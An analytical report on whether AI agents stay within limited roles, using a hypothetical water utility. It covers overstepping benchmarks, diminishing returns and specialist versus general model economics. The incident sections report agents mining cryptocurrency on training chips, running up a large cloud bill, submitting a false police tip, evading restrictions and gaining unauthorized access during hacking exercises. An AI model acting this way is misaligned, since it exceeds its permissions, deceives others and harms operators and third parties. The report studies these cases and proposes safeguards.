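The safest framework differs between benchmarks. OpenHands had the lowest rates in OverEager-Gen, but OpenHands running the model GLM-5 had the highest rate of any combination in SNARE, at 57.20 per cent. Frameworks accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in SNARE and models for 21 per cent, with the rest due to how particular frameworks and models combined. In AuthorizationBench, average rates varied less between the three frameworks (18.1 to 19.7 per cent) than between models (15.4 to 23.7 per cent).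 One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues gave all three frameworks the same tools for the task, including the same way of asking the user.

I wouldn't rank frameworks on this evidence, but it does show that the same model can overstep at different rates in different products. If the water system's vendor kept the same model but changed the software around it, the utility would need to test the system again.

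### Agents that took computing power

Much of the overstepping in these benchmarks involves files, messages and passwords. The argument that resources are useful for almost any goal is about things like computing power and money. Agents have taken these in a few real incidents.

In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team at Alibaba describes an incident involving ROME, a model it trained to write software and use tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the alerts kept recurring, and their times matched episodes in the training logs when the agent was using tools and running code.

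An AI agent diverted some of the chips meant for its own training to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to and its task didn't require it. The team that trained the agent calls this an "instrumental side effect" of learning by trial and error. The team then created training examples in which agents avoid such behaviour.

The account doesn't show that the agent was acquiring resources for its own ends. It gives no amount or duration for the mining, and it doesn't describe the agent spending any proceeds or planning to. An agent learning by trial and error tries many things that lead nowhere, and this agent's training data presumably contained plenty of text about mining, so it may have tried mining without any further goal. The incident does show that an agent can take resources it has no reason to take for its assigned task, so assigning a narrow task isn't enough to limit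 an agent's use of resources.

In the other incident, an agent used far more resources than its assigned task needed. The network engineer Lan Tian documented the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. DN42 is a network that hobbyists run, mostly on small rented servers, to practise the techniques used to run the internet. According to InfoQ (2026), an operator gave the agent full access to an account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and a deadline for scanning the network.

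The agent decided it needed five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus other services, to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity in case something failed. It then submitted its setup instructions repeatedly, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed about a day later, after a charge of $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

The agent arguably had permission for this, since its operator had given it the whole account without a spending limit. But the operator would surely have refused if the agent had shown them the price first, so by the test from the start of this report, the growth came from the system's own choices. Scanning a network also has a natural end. The agent either added spare capacity to be surer of reaching that end, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its 32 paperclips, or copied what engineers do for large commercial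 systems without checking whether a hobby network needed it. A spending limit would have stopped the growth in either case.

### Incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what its Claude models did on real websites during tests and work inside the company. The models ran commands on outside servers, submitted forms they shouldn't have, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and exceeded the limits of a tool for reading web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

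In one case, Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, buying things and several other actions, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The tip ended up as spam, and the police never investigated it. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them.

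A written scope that only lists banned actions works for those actions, as it did for Claude Code, but leaves the agent to guess about everything else. The water utility could instead list what its system may do and require it to ask before doing anything not on the list. The engineers would have to answer more questions, but the system would be less likely to do something they didn't expect.

Most of the cases fit a pattern Anthropic calls persistence, according to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026). When Claude couldn't finish a task within its instructions, it found a way around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of these failures, but points out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

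More serious incidents had come to light earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 spent hours trying to create accounts and find cryptocurrency.

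Here an agent sought money and access because they would help it reach another goal, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. That goal was to win a fictional hacking challenge, not to become more powerful in general.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. Such incidents therefore seem to be very rare, but four in 481 million doesn't measure how often agents overstep, because most of the transcripts showed no sign that the agent could reach the internet and the search was for severe cases. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four.

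AI agents can act outside their assigned scope much more often when they have the opportunity and a task that encourages aggressive behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

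### Overstepping for a task and accumulating for good

Most of the evidence so far shows agents acting outside their scope without keeping any extra resources, for example by borrowing a server to finish a job and then giving it back. An agent would be expanding if it kept the server and used it to get another.

| Case | What the agent took or sought | When it stopped | Evidence of building on its gains |
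| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | Training chips, for mining | Alerts matched particular training episodes | None reported |
| Cloud bill | Rented machines, many of them duplicates | After about a day, when the operator shut it down | None beyond the scan |
| Mythos 5 hacking exercise | Accounts and cryptocurrency | After hours of trying | Sought them for the exercise |
| Anthropic's October cases | Mostly data, and access to websites | Not a continuing campaign | None reported |

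*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public register, offers some reassurance that people would notice an agent that kept going beyond its scope. It scores each incident for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and how much it tried to hide. In 25 incidents, the agent did both to some degree. But no agent in the register effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. The register can only include incidents that somebody found, though, and an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be less likely to appear there.

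The benchmarks provide almost no evidence on this point, because an agent can't accumulate much in a five-minute run and can't carry anything into the next task if the researchers start each one in a fresh environment. The OpenAI agents that used a shared message board to coordinate attacks are more worrying than anything in the benchmarks, because a message board lets one agent build on what another has done.

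An agent can also accumulate resources without having that as a goal. Suppose the water system rents a server for 1 task in every 200 and fails to cancel it. At 1,000 tasks a week, it would have 260 extra servers after a year, even though it rented each one for a particular job. Permissions can pile up in the same way if engineers grant them for one repair and never withdraw them. This counts as expansion under the definition used here, and the remedy is routine cleanup, with rentals that expire and permissions that lapse when the job is done.

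A better test would give an agent a long series of unrelated jobs over several weeks, with the same accounts and memory. After each job, the researchers would count the machines, money, permissions and running copies that the agent still had. If these returned to their starting levels after each job, the overstepping would be ending with the task. If they rose from job to job, the researchers could remove the agent's memory and see whether they still rose. That would help show whether the agent was forgetting to shut down servers or planning to accumulate resources.

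## Diminishing returns and the limits of single tasks

An AI system might stop gathering resources because more of them no longer help it. Ten times the computing power might barely improve the water system's forecasts of demand, and better forecasts might barely improve the water supply. The pumps and reservoirs can also use only so much money and electricity. These limits are separate, so a system that has reached one may still have good reasons to expand.

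### More computing power, slightly fewer errors

Early research on language models measured performance by the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell with computing power roughly according to a power law:

L(C) = kC^(−a)

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *k* is a constant, and *a* determines how quickly the loss falls. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a value of about 0.054 for *a*. If we round that to 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power.

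Later versions of the law add a floor, the loss that would remain however much computing power was used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the formula as L(C) = L∞ + AC^(−a), where L∞ is the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2, of which half is irreducible and the other half falls with computing power at an exponent of 0.1. Ten times the computing power cuts the total loss by 10 per cent, almost the same as in the formula without a floor. But after ten such increases the loss is 1.1, and it can never go below 1, whereas the formula without a floor predicts 0.63. Both curves are fitted to a limited range of data, so neither reliably predicts the loss far outside that range.

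### Why small improvements can matter

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy can make a big difference to long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the number of steps it can complete at even odds is

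H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

If an agent has a 0.99 probability of getting each step right, independently of the others, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Raising that probability to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to its accuracy per step but lets it complete about 693 steps with the same chance of success.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a long task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink as models grew,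 although the researchers tested at most four sizes from each family.

A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent would have lasted 69 turns, so accuracy must have fallen. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the researchers planted more wrong ones. Larger models were less affected by a long history but still copied their own mistakes, as the hedge fund agents in an earlier section adopted the drift of the agents they replaced. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem.

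The researchers also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in a single reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176 and Claude-4 Sonnet 432. If each step is equally reliable, these results correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.990 and 99.948 per cent, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points produced a fivefold difference in length. Both models are now outdated, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work. In real tasks an agent can often undo a mistake, which the formula ignores.

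Newer evidence is mixed on whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the risk rises, and that performance sometimes collapses within 16 steps that the agent chose for itself. It advises companies to plan for shorter tasks than the formula suggests. Other researchers, including Toby Ord, who first proposed a constant risk, have concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

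*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the risk of failure can appear to fall during a task only because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent gets 90 per cent of steps right on half its tasks and 99.9 per cent on the other half. About 5 per cent of all runs fail at the first step. After 50 steps, only 0.15 per cent of the surviving runs fail at the next step, because nearly all of them are on easy tasks. The agent hasn't become more reliable on any task. Researchers can distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk by running the same tasks repeatedly.

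### What the formula leaves out

Computing power still brings diminishing returns under the step-accuracy formula. When p is close to 1, H is approximately 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error per step doubles the task length. As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains, the error rate and the task length therefore express the same progress in two ways. If the error per step fell as C^(−0.05), ten times the computing power would lengthen tasks by only 12 per cent. Going from 69 steps to 693 would take 10²⁰ times the computing power.

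Actual progress has been far faster. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, which is almost sevenfold growth a year. With an exponent of 0.05, computing power would have had to grow more than 10¹⁶-fold a year to produce this. Either errors on real tasks fall much faster with computing power than the loss did in early research, or most of the improvement has come from something else, such as better training methods. The shallow curve for loss is therefore weak evidence that a capable system would run out of uses for more computing power.

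However, being able to complete longer tasks helps a system only if it has longer tasks to do. Suppose the water system's daily plan takes 20 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of completing the 20-step plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 12% |
| 99% | 69 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 98.0% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99.8% |

The last improvement lets the system do tasks ten times as long, but raises its chance of completing the daily plan by less than two percentage points. To benefit more from the improvement, the utility would have to give the system a longer job, such as planning the next decade's pipe replacements. An improvement can therefore add little in a system's current role even when it would add much more in a closely related one.

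### Tasks with a proven limit

For a few tasks, a mathematical proof shows how much improvement is still possible. MRI scanners and mobile phones use the Fourier transform to split a signal into its component frequencies. The standard method, from 1965, takes about n log n operations for n samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof, released by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, that about n times the square root of log n operations are enough and that no method can do substantially better. A computer proof checker has verified both parts of the proof.

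The proof applies to linear circuits, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two available values. For a signal with a million samples, log n is roughly 20 and its square root is roughly 4.5, so anyone could cut the number of operations by at most a factor of four or five, before allowing for the constants that the formula leaves out. A superintelligence limited to such circuits couldn't do much better than a very good engineer.

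But the model leaves out the time spent moving data, which Maier notes is a large part of the running time in practice, so a system might still gain from faster memory. The proof also limits the savings on each transform, not the number of transforms someone might want. A scanner that processes a fixed number of images a day would soon have little use for more chips, but a company that sold transforms by the million would keep buying them as long as it had customers.

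Limits that experts believe in but have not proved are less reliable. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, recalls that mathematicians widely believed n log n operations to be the best possible for multiplying whole numbers. An AI-generated algorithm beat that in October 2026. Experts can also expect too much improvement. Many had expected methods for multiplying two n × n matrices to get arbitrarily close to n² operations, but Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports a proof that the exponent can't go below 9/4. If a system seems to have nothing left to improve, perhaps nobody has found the improvement yet.

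### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The atmosphere amplifies small errors in the measurements a weather forecast starts from, which limits how far ahead the forecast is useful. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with error e becomes useless, at error E, after d log₂(E/e) days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy then adds about 3.3d days. Returns diminish steeply, but under this assumption there is no upper limit on how far ahead forecasts can be useful.

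The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in the 1960s that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to them. Each improvement in the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days, and each later one added a fifth as much as the one before it, all the improvements together would never add more than 6.25 days.

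*What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and Emanuel, 2019) used detailed simulations and found that such a limit probably exists. Useful day-to-day weather forecasts reached about 10 days ahead, and cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth would add up to five more days. Mainz University's *The limits of weather forecasting* describes a similar estimate of four or five extra days.

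In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) conclude that large weather patterns may be predictable for much longer than two weeks. They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts until the results matched the actual weather. The adjusted forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and still slightly better than chance at 33.

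Vonich and Hakim's method needs to know the later weather in advance, so it can't yet produce a real forecast. Its adjustments to the starting conditions also partly corrected GraphCast's own flaws. The same adjusted conditions reduced four-day errors by 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather, another AI model, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. AI weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, because their training data leave out the small, fast processes that cause it. The models therefore can't settle whether this growth limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Leaving it out does make their forecasts more accurate. Versions of Pangu-Weather that advance 24 hours at a time give useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one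 hour at a time, and comes closer to the real growth of errors, does so for only 2.0 days.

I think the two-week limit is a reasonable working assumption for real forecasts, but less secure than it looked in 2019. Even if it holds, it limits the total gain from all of a forecasting system's resources combined, and the system may still have much to gain from more of some of them. If a system already had more computing power than it could use, better measurements might still improve its forecasts, which would give it a reason to seek access to more satellites.

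### How much money a trading strategy can use

Automated trading is an example of a niche that can absorb only a limited amount of a resource. The hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies uses algorithms to trade stocks, bonds and commodities for its Medallion fund. Its founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, believed that the algorithms would stop working if the fund got too large. A big order uses up the best available prices, so a fund pays more per unit as it buys more.

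According to Fortune (2024), Simons stopped taking new money from Medallion's clients in 1993 and removed all outside investors in 2005. The fund also paid out its profits every year, which kept it at around $10 billion. It still had opportunities to grow. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund rises 41% in 2009, RIEF falls* (2010) reports that it held $9 billion and gained 41 per cent in 2009, after very high fees.

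A fund that earns 41 per cent may still have reason to turn away money, because the decision depends on how much the next dollar would earn. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fund of x billion dollars makes a yearly profit of 0.8x − 0.04x² billion. The first term is the return on its ideas, and the second is what it loses by moving prices.

| Size of fund | Yearly profit | Average return | Return on the next dollar |
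| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | $3.0 billion | 60% | 40% |
| $8.75 billion | $3.9 billion | 45% | 10% |
| $10 billion | $4.0 billion | 40% | 0% |
| $15 billion | $3.0 billion | 20% | −40% |

If the owners can earn 10 per cent elsewhere, they should stop at $8.75 billion, even though the fund's average return is still 45 per cent. Growing to $15 billion would reduce their profit.

In another part of the market, traders compete on speed. When news changes a share's value, the fastest firms race to trade at the old price before anyone withdraws it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015.

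There was about one race a minute in each large company's shares, and a race typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about half a tick, a tick being the smallest amount by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that all such races in the world's stock markets were worth on the order of $5 billion a year.

That total limits what any trading system can earn from being fast. A firm that already won every race would gain nothing from a faster computer. But six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses, and each could still gain by winning more races against the other five. The industry as a whole can therefore have nothing left to gain from speed while each firm keeps buying faster equipment.

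### Where the spare resources go

While Medallion stayed small, Renaissance grew by opening other funds to outside investors. Hedge Fund Alpha puts those funds' holdings of US shares at $63.9 billion in early 2026, more than six times Medallion's usual size. The funds have often done much worse than Medallion. Fortune reports that in 2020 Medallion gained 76 per cent while the public funds had double-digit losses. Renaissance still had reason to run them, because it earns fees on money that Medallion couldn't have used.

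The same reasoning applies to computing power. Suppose x servers are worth 10 ln(1 + x) thousand dollars a year to the water supply, and the utility could earn $1,000 a year per server by using them to trade electricity. Returns in the water niche diminish, since one more server adds about 10/(1 + x) thousand dollars a year, which falls to $1,000 at nine servers. A utility with 100 servers should therefore keep nine for water and use 91 for trading. Those 91 would have added about $23,000 a year to the value of the water supply, but they earn $91,000 from trading.

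If the utility moves the servers and has the same AI system do the trading, the system expands with its owner's permission. The system might also move the servers itself, and it wouldn't need to care about money to do so, since it could spend the profits on spare pumps. Diminishing returns would stop it from expanding only if everything it could get by buying or trading, directly or indirectly, stopped being worth the trouble. At that point its goal is satiable, at least in practice, and the earlier arguments about such goals apply.

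Better models can make the problem worse. If the water system's job takes all nine of its servers and an upgrade cuts that to three, the other six become available for something else.

One remedy is for the utility to give the water system a fixed allotment, take back whatever it doesn't use, and forbid it to sell or reassign the rest. Spare resources would then return to the utility instead of accumulating with the system, just as Medallion paid out its profits to investors each year. But this rule doesn't limit the utility, which still has 91 servers that could earn more elsewhere. If it bought a separate trading program to run on them, the water system would stay in its niche. But if the water system's model can already trade electricity, giving it the second job may be cheaper.

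## The cost of specialist and general models

A utility that wants software to trade electricity can use the general model that already runs its pumps, or pay for a specialist model that only trades. It could also use a specialist for the pumps, and if a cheap one runs them well, the utility doesn't need a capable general model for that job.

The price of each task is only part of the comparison. Someone has to collect examples for the specialist, train it, test it, host it, and retrain it when the pipes or tariffs change. A general model requires much less of this work from the buyer because its vendor maintains it for all customers, but it usually costs more to run. Mistakes and delays matter too. A small model on a computer at the pumping station can answer in a fraction of a second and keeps working when the internet connection fails. For a valve that has to close quickly, this may be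 reason enough to choose the small model, whatever the price.

### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose a specialist costs F to build and s for each task, while a general model costs g for each task and nothing to build. After N tasks the buyer has spent F + sN on the specialist or gN on the general model. The two are equal when

N = F/(g − s)

If the specialist costs $200,000 to build and 0.1 cents per task, and the general model costs 2 cents per task, the specialist saves 1.9 cents per task and breaks even at about 10.5 million tasks ($200,000 / $0.019). Below that volume, the general model is cheaper overall, even though it costs 20 times as much per task.

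A city water system that used a specialist model for 1,000 tasks a week would take about 200 years to break even. A vendor that sold the same model to forty such cities would break even in about five years. If one city's model instead adjusted the pumps at 20 stations once a minute, it would break even in a year. Specialist models therefore suit work that one buyer repeats constantly or that many buyers need.

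If the general model's price halves to 1 cent, the break-even volume more than doubles, to about 22 million tasks, because the specialist's price hasn't changed. If the general model's price falls to half a cent, the break-even volume is 50 million tasks, and at a tenth of a cent the specialist never pays for itself.

The general model's price can also fall after the buyer has paid for the specialist. In this invented example, the buyer has 5 million tasks a year and that price halves every year.

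| Year | General price per task | Saved by using the specialist | Total saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.02 | $95,000 | $95,000 |
| 2 | $0.01 | $45,000 | $140,000 |
| 3 | $0.005 | $20,000 | $160,000 |
| 4 | $0.0025 | $7,500 | $167,500 |
| 5 | $0.00125 | $1,250 | $168,750 |

In the sixth year the general model becomes cheaper per task, so the buyer never recovers the $200,000. If prices had stayed constant, the buyer would have recovered it in just over two years.

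Specialists may still survive, because better chips and software also make small models cheaper to run, and AI systems that write code can make them cheaper to build. If F, g and s all halve, the break-even volume stays at 10.5 million. The specialist's niche shrinks when the price of general models falls faster than the cost of building a specialist.

Errors can matter more than any of these prices. Suppose the general model gets 1 per cent of tasks wrong and the specialist 1.2 per cent. If a mistake costs 50 cents to correct, the full cost of a task is 2.5 cents with the general model and 0.7 cents with the specialist, and the break-even volume barely changes. If a mistake costs $10, the full costs are 12.0 and 12.1 cents, so the specialist never breaks even, although its price per task before errors is a twentieth of the general model's. With mistakes still at $10, a specialist with an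 error rate of 0.8 per cent would break even after about 5 million tasks.

A specialist model may start out more accurate and then lose its lead as general models improve. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on a mixture of financial and general text. Later that year, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's general model at the time, did better on several financial tests. Buyers could now rent a stronger model instead of building their own.

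### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that companies use large general models for far too much. Most of the calls an agent makes to its language model are narrow and repetitive, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format. A small model could handle many of these calls. The paper defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

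They say that running a model with 7 billion parameters takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the time, energy and computing operations needed for one with 70 to 175 billion. That figure comes from a survey and several web articles, not from their own measurements. They also estimated how many calls in three open-source agents a suitable small model could take over. The last column below shows how much of the running cost would remain if a small model were 20 times cheaper and every call now cost the same.

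| Agent | What it does | Calls a small model could handle | Running cost left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaGPT | Imitates the staff of a software company | 60% | 43% |
| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | 40% | 62% |
| Cradle | Operates programs through the screen | 70% | 34% |

The estimates are Belcak and colleagues' judgements about what each agent's calls involve, and they didn't test them by replacing the calls and measuring the results. The remaining calls are the hard ones, such as designing a program's architecture or recovering from an unexpected error, and they probably cost more than average. Replacing the other calls would then save a smaller share of the total cost than their share of the calls, even if the small model were free.

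Belcak and colleagues concede that hosting may cancel the cost advantage of small models. Suppose a server costs $17,500 a year and can handle 17.5 million tasks. At full load each task costs a tenth of a cent, but at 5 per cent of full load each costs 2 cents, the same as the general model in the earlier example. The vendor of a general model can keep its servers busy with requests from thousands of customers, while one utility's pump model may sit idle most of the night. Staff to maintain the server cost extra. Belcak and colleagues call the economics highly case-specific, though they expect better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure to favour small models.

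In their method for switching, the company first records the general model's calls and removes private data. It then groups similar requests and trains a small model on each group to replace the general model. They suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb.

The general model usually keeps part of the job, however. If the small model passes 10 per cent of tasks to it, the average cost is 0.3 cents per task instead of 2 cents, and the break-even volume rises only to about 11.8 million tasks. In the water system, the small model would handle ordinary nights and the general model would take over for burst mains and power cuts. The general model's workload would fall by nine-tenths, but it might keep all its access. Its remaining tasks would also be the unusual ones, for which the engineers are least likely to have written down what it may do.

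*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes replacing the large general model with a society of small experts. A modest general model would receive a question about a new drug, for example, and send the legal part to one expert and the biochemistry to another. The paper's main economic argument is that running models now takes more energy than training them, so using a giant model for every query is wasteful when a few small ones would do.

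Each expert in such a society would stay in its niche because it couldn't work outside it, but the society as a whole might not stay within a limited role. Someone can extend it to a new field by adding an expert, without retraining the others. To a buyer, a collection of specialists that can cover any field is a general system with replaceable parts.

### A market with one generalist in it

If narrow agents competed with an agent that could do all their jobs, we might expect the broader agent to take over. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an artificial market. At each step of a task, every agent whose instructions fit the situation bids, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its action earns. An agent can therefore make money by leaving the work in a state that another agent will pay to take over.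 Agents also pay rent, and those that go bankrupt disappear. The richest produce new agents with slightly altered instructions.

One set of tasks consisted of questions about companies' financial filings, with 30 for training and 20 for testing. The market had four tools, and each ordinary agent could use only one. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist that could use all four. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks, then fell back to one and stayed there, while the agents that searched company filings and those that searched the web increased to roughly five to eight of each.

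Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the agents' instructions evolved. The filings agents acquired precise rules about common mistakes in working with filings, such as using the wrong fiscal year or confusing one division's figures with the company total. The generalist's instructions became a long list of sensible precautions for every kind of work, and a narrower agent could usually outbid it at any particular step.

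The experiment provides little evidence about the cost of specialist models, because every agent ran on the same general model with fixed weights. The specialists were that model with one tool and narrow instructions. Bids didn't reflect computing costs either, because a newcomer bid slightly more than its strongest rival and could never change its bid. The market also ran for only thirty tasks, and the generalist never died out.

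The advantage in performance was modest too. Without the added generalist, the trained market answered 12 of the 20 test questions correctly (60 per cent), while a single agent with every tool answered 9 (45 per cent). In a separate comparison, the full market averaged 52.5 per cent, a lead of one and a half questions. Other kinds of work may favour breadth. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) reports that groups of generalist agents did better at generating, choosing and coordinating, while groups of specialists with a few generalist mediators did better at negotiating.

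The experiment is still relevant to niches because each filings agent was a capable system in a limited role. The shared model behind it could have used the other tools if it had had access to them. The limited role was also profitable. But the agents couldn't acquire other tools, so the fact that they stayed with one isn't evidence that they would have turned others down. The successful agents also grew in number, from a few copies to as many as eight.

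### Does breadth make a model worse at one job?

Specialists would have a lasting advantage if a model had to give up some skill at one job to learn others. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves that it doesn't have to. The theorem is about which situations a model can tell apart. If two situations call for different predictions and the model treats them as the same, some of its predictions will be worse than they had to be. This avoidable loss can be zero but never negative.

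If a general model has zero avoidable loss on an even mixture of tasks, it must also have zero avoidable loss on each task, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only when all of them are zero. No specialist can then beat it, even on the specialist's own task. A specialist, however, may have merged situations whose differences matter for other tasks. A pump model might treat Sundays and public holidays alike because people use the same amount of water on both. If electricity prices differ between them, the model will trade electricity badly.

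Real general models don't reach zero loss, and their average loss can be small even when the loss on one task is large. If the average over 100 tasks is 0.01, the loss on one of them could be as high as 1. The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it has. Dalla Riva tested the framework on very small models so that every quantity could be measured, and doesn't claim to have modelled commercial systems.

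The model also needs enough capacity to keep all the distinctions that its tasks require. *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (Stiles and Wornell, 2026) shows what happens when a model can keep only a limited number of bits about each input, which is different from limiting its size or the amount of computation it uses. In the paper's simplified mathematical setting, the input has several independent features. A specialist uses all its bits on a few of these features, while a generalist divides its bits evenly among all of them.

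With 16 features, of which the specialist covers four, their formulas give these results:

| Bits kept per input | Uncertainty left in the specialist's four features | Uncertainty left in its other twelve | Uncertainty left in all of the generalist's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.4% | 100% | 25% |
| 64 | Almost none | 100% | 0.4% |

Stiles and Wornell prove that the specialist does better than the generalist when bits are scarce and worse when they are plentiful, provided the specialist's features matter more than average and some of the features it ignores matter too. If the job depends only on the specialist's four features, ignoring the others does no harm. But the generalist's disadvantage still shrinks towards zero as the number of bits grows, and the choice then depends on price again.

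General models are also easier to adapt. A utility can narrow one in an afternoon by writing instructions and giving it only the tools for the pumps. Broadening a specialist is harder. Dalla Riva shows that if a model with fixed weights treats two situations identically under every prompt, no prompt can make it distinguish them. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that a pump model without the distinctions needed for trading must be trained further.

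Instructions may not narrow a general model perfectly. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) argues that such a model tends to learn more than any one task needs, and may still miss what matters for the task or confuse it with things that don't matter. Further training on the task can help. Instructions also leave the model's other abilities intact, so the utility can widen the role again as quickly as it narrowed it.

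### Folding proteins

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for specialization in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that, because resources are limited, a system that uses all its training and computing power on one task should do better at it than a system that spreads the same amount over many. Training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can also make a model worse when they require conflicting changes to its parameters. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded because its design and training were aimed at that one problem. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match it.

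This argument holds when both models are developed on the same budget, but buyers rarely compare such models. The developer of a general model can spread a large training cost over millions of customers, while a specialist's developer must recover its costs from one market. The general developer can therefore devote a smaller share of its effort to a field and still put in more than the specialist's developer does, as was the case with one of BloombergGPT's competitors.

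Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system could match a specialist by developing specialized parts inside itself. They propose that AI research aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't, rather than for machines with one permanent job. They would measure progress by how fast a system picks up new skills. Such a system might work on one task at a time, but it would be very good at moving to a new one.

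A general model can also work in a specialist model's field without replacing that model. Belcak and colleagues point out that one language model can call another as a tool, and a general model could use a system like AlphaFold in the same way.

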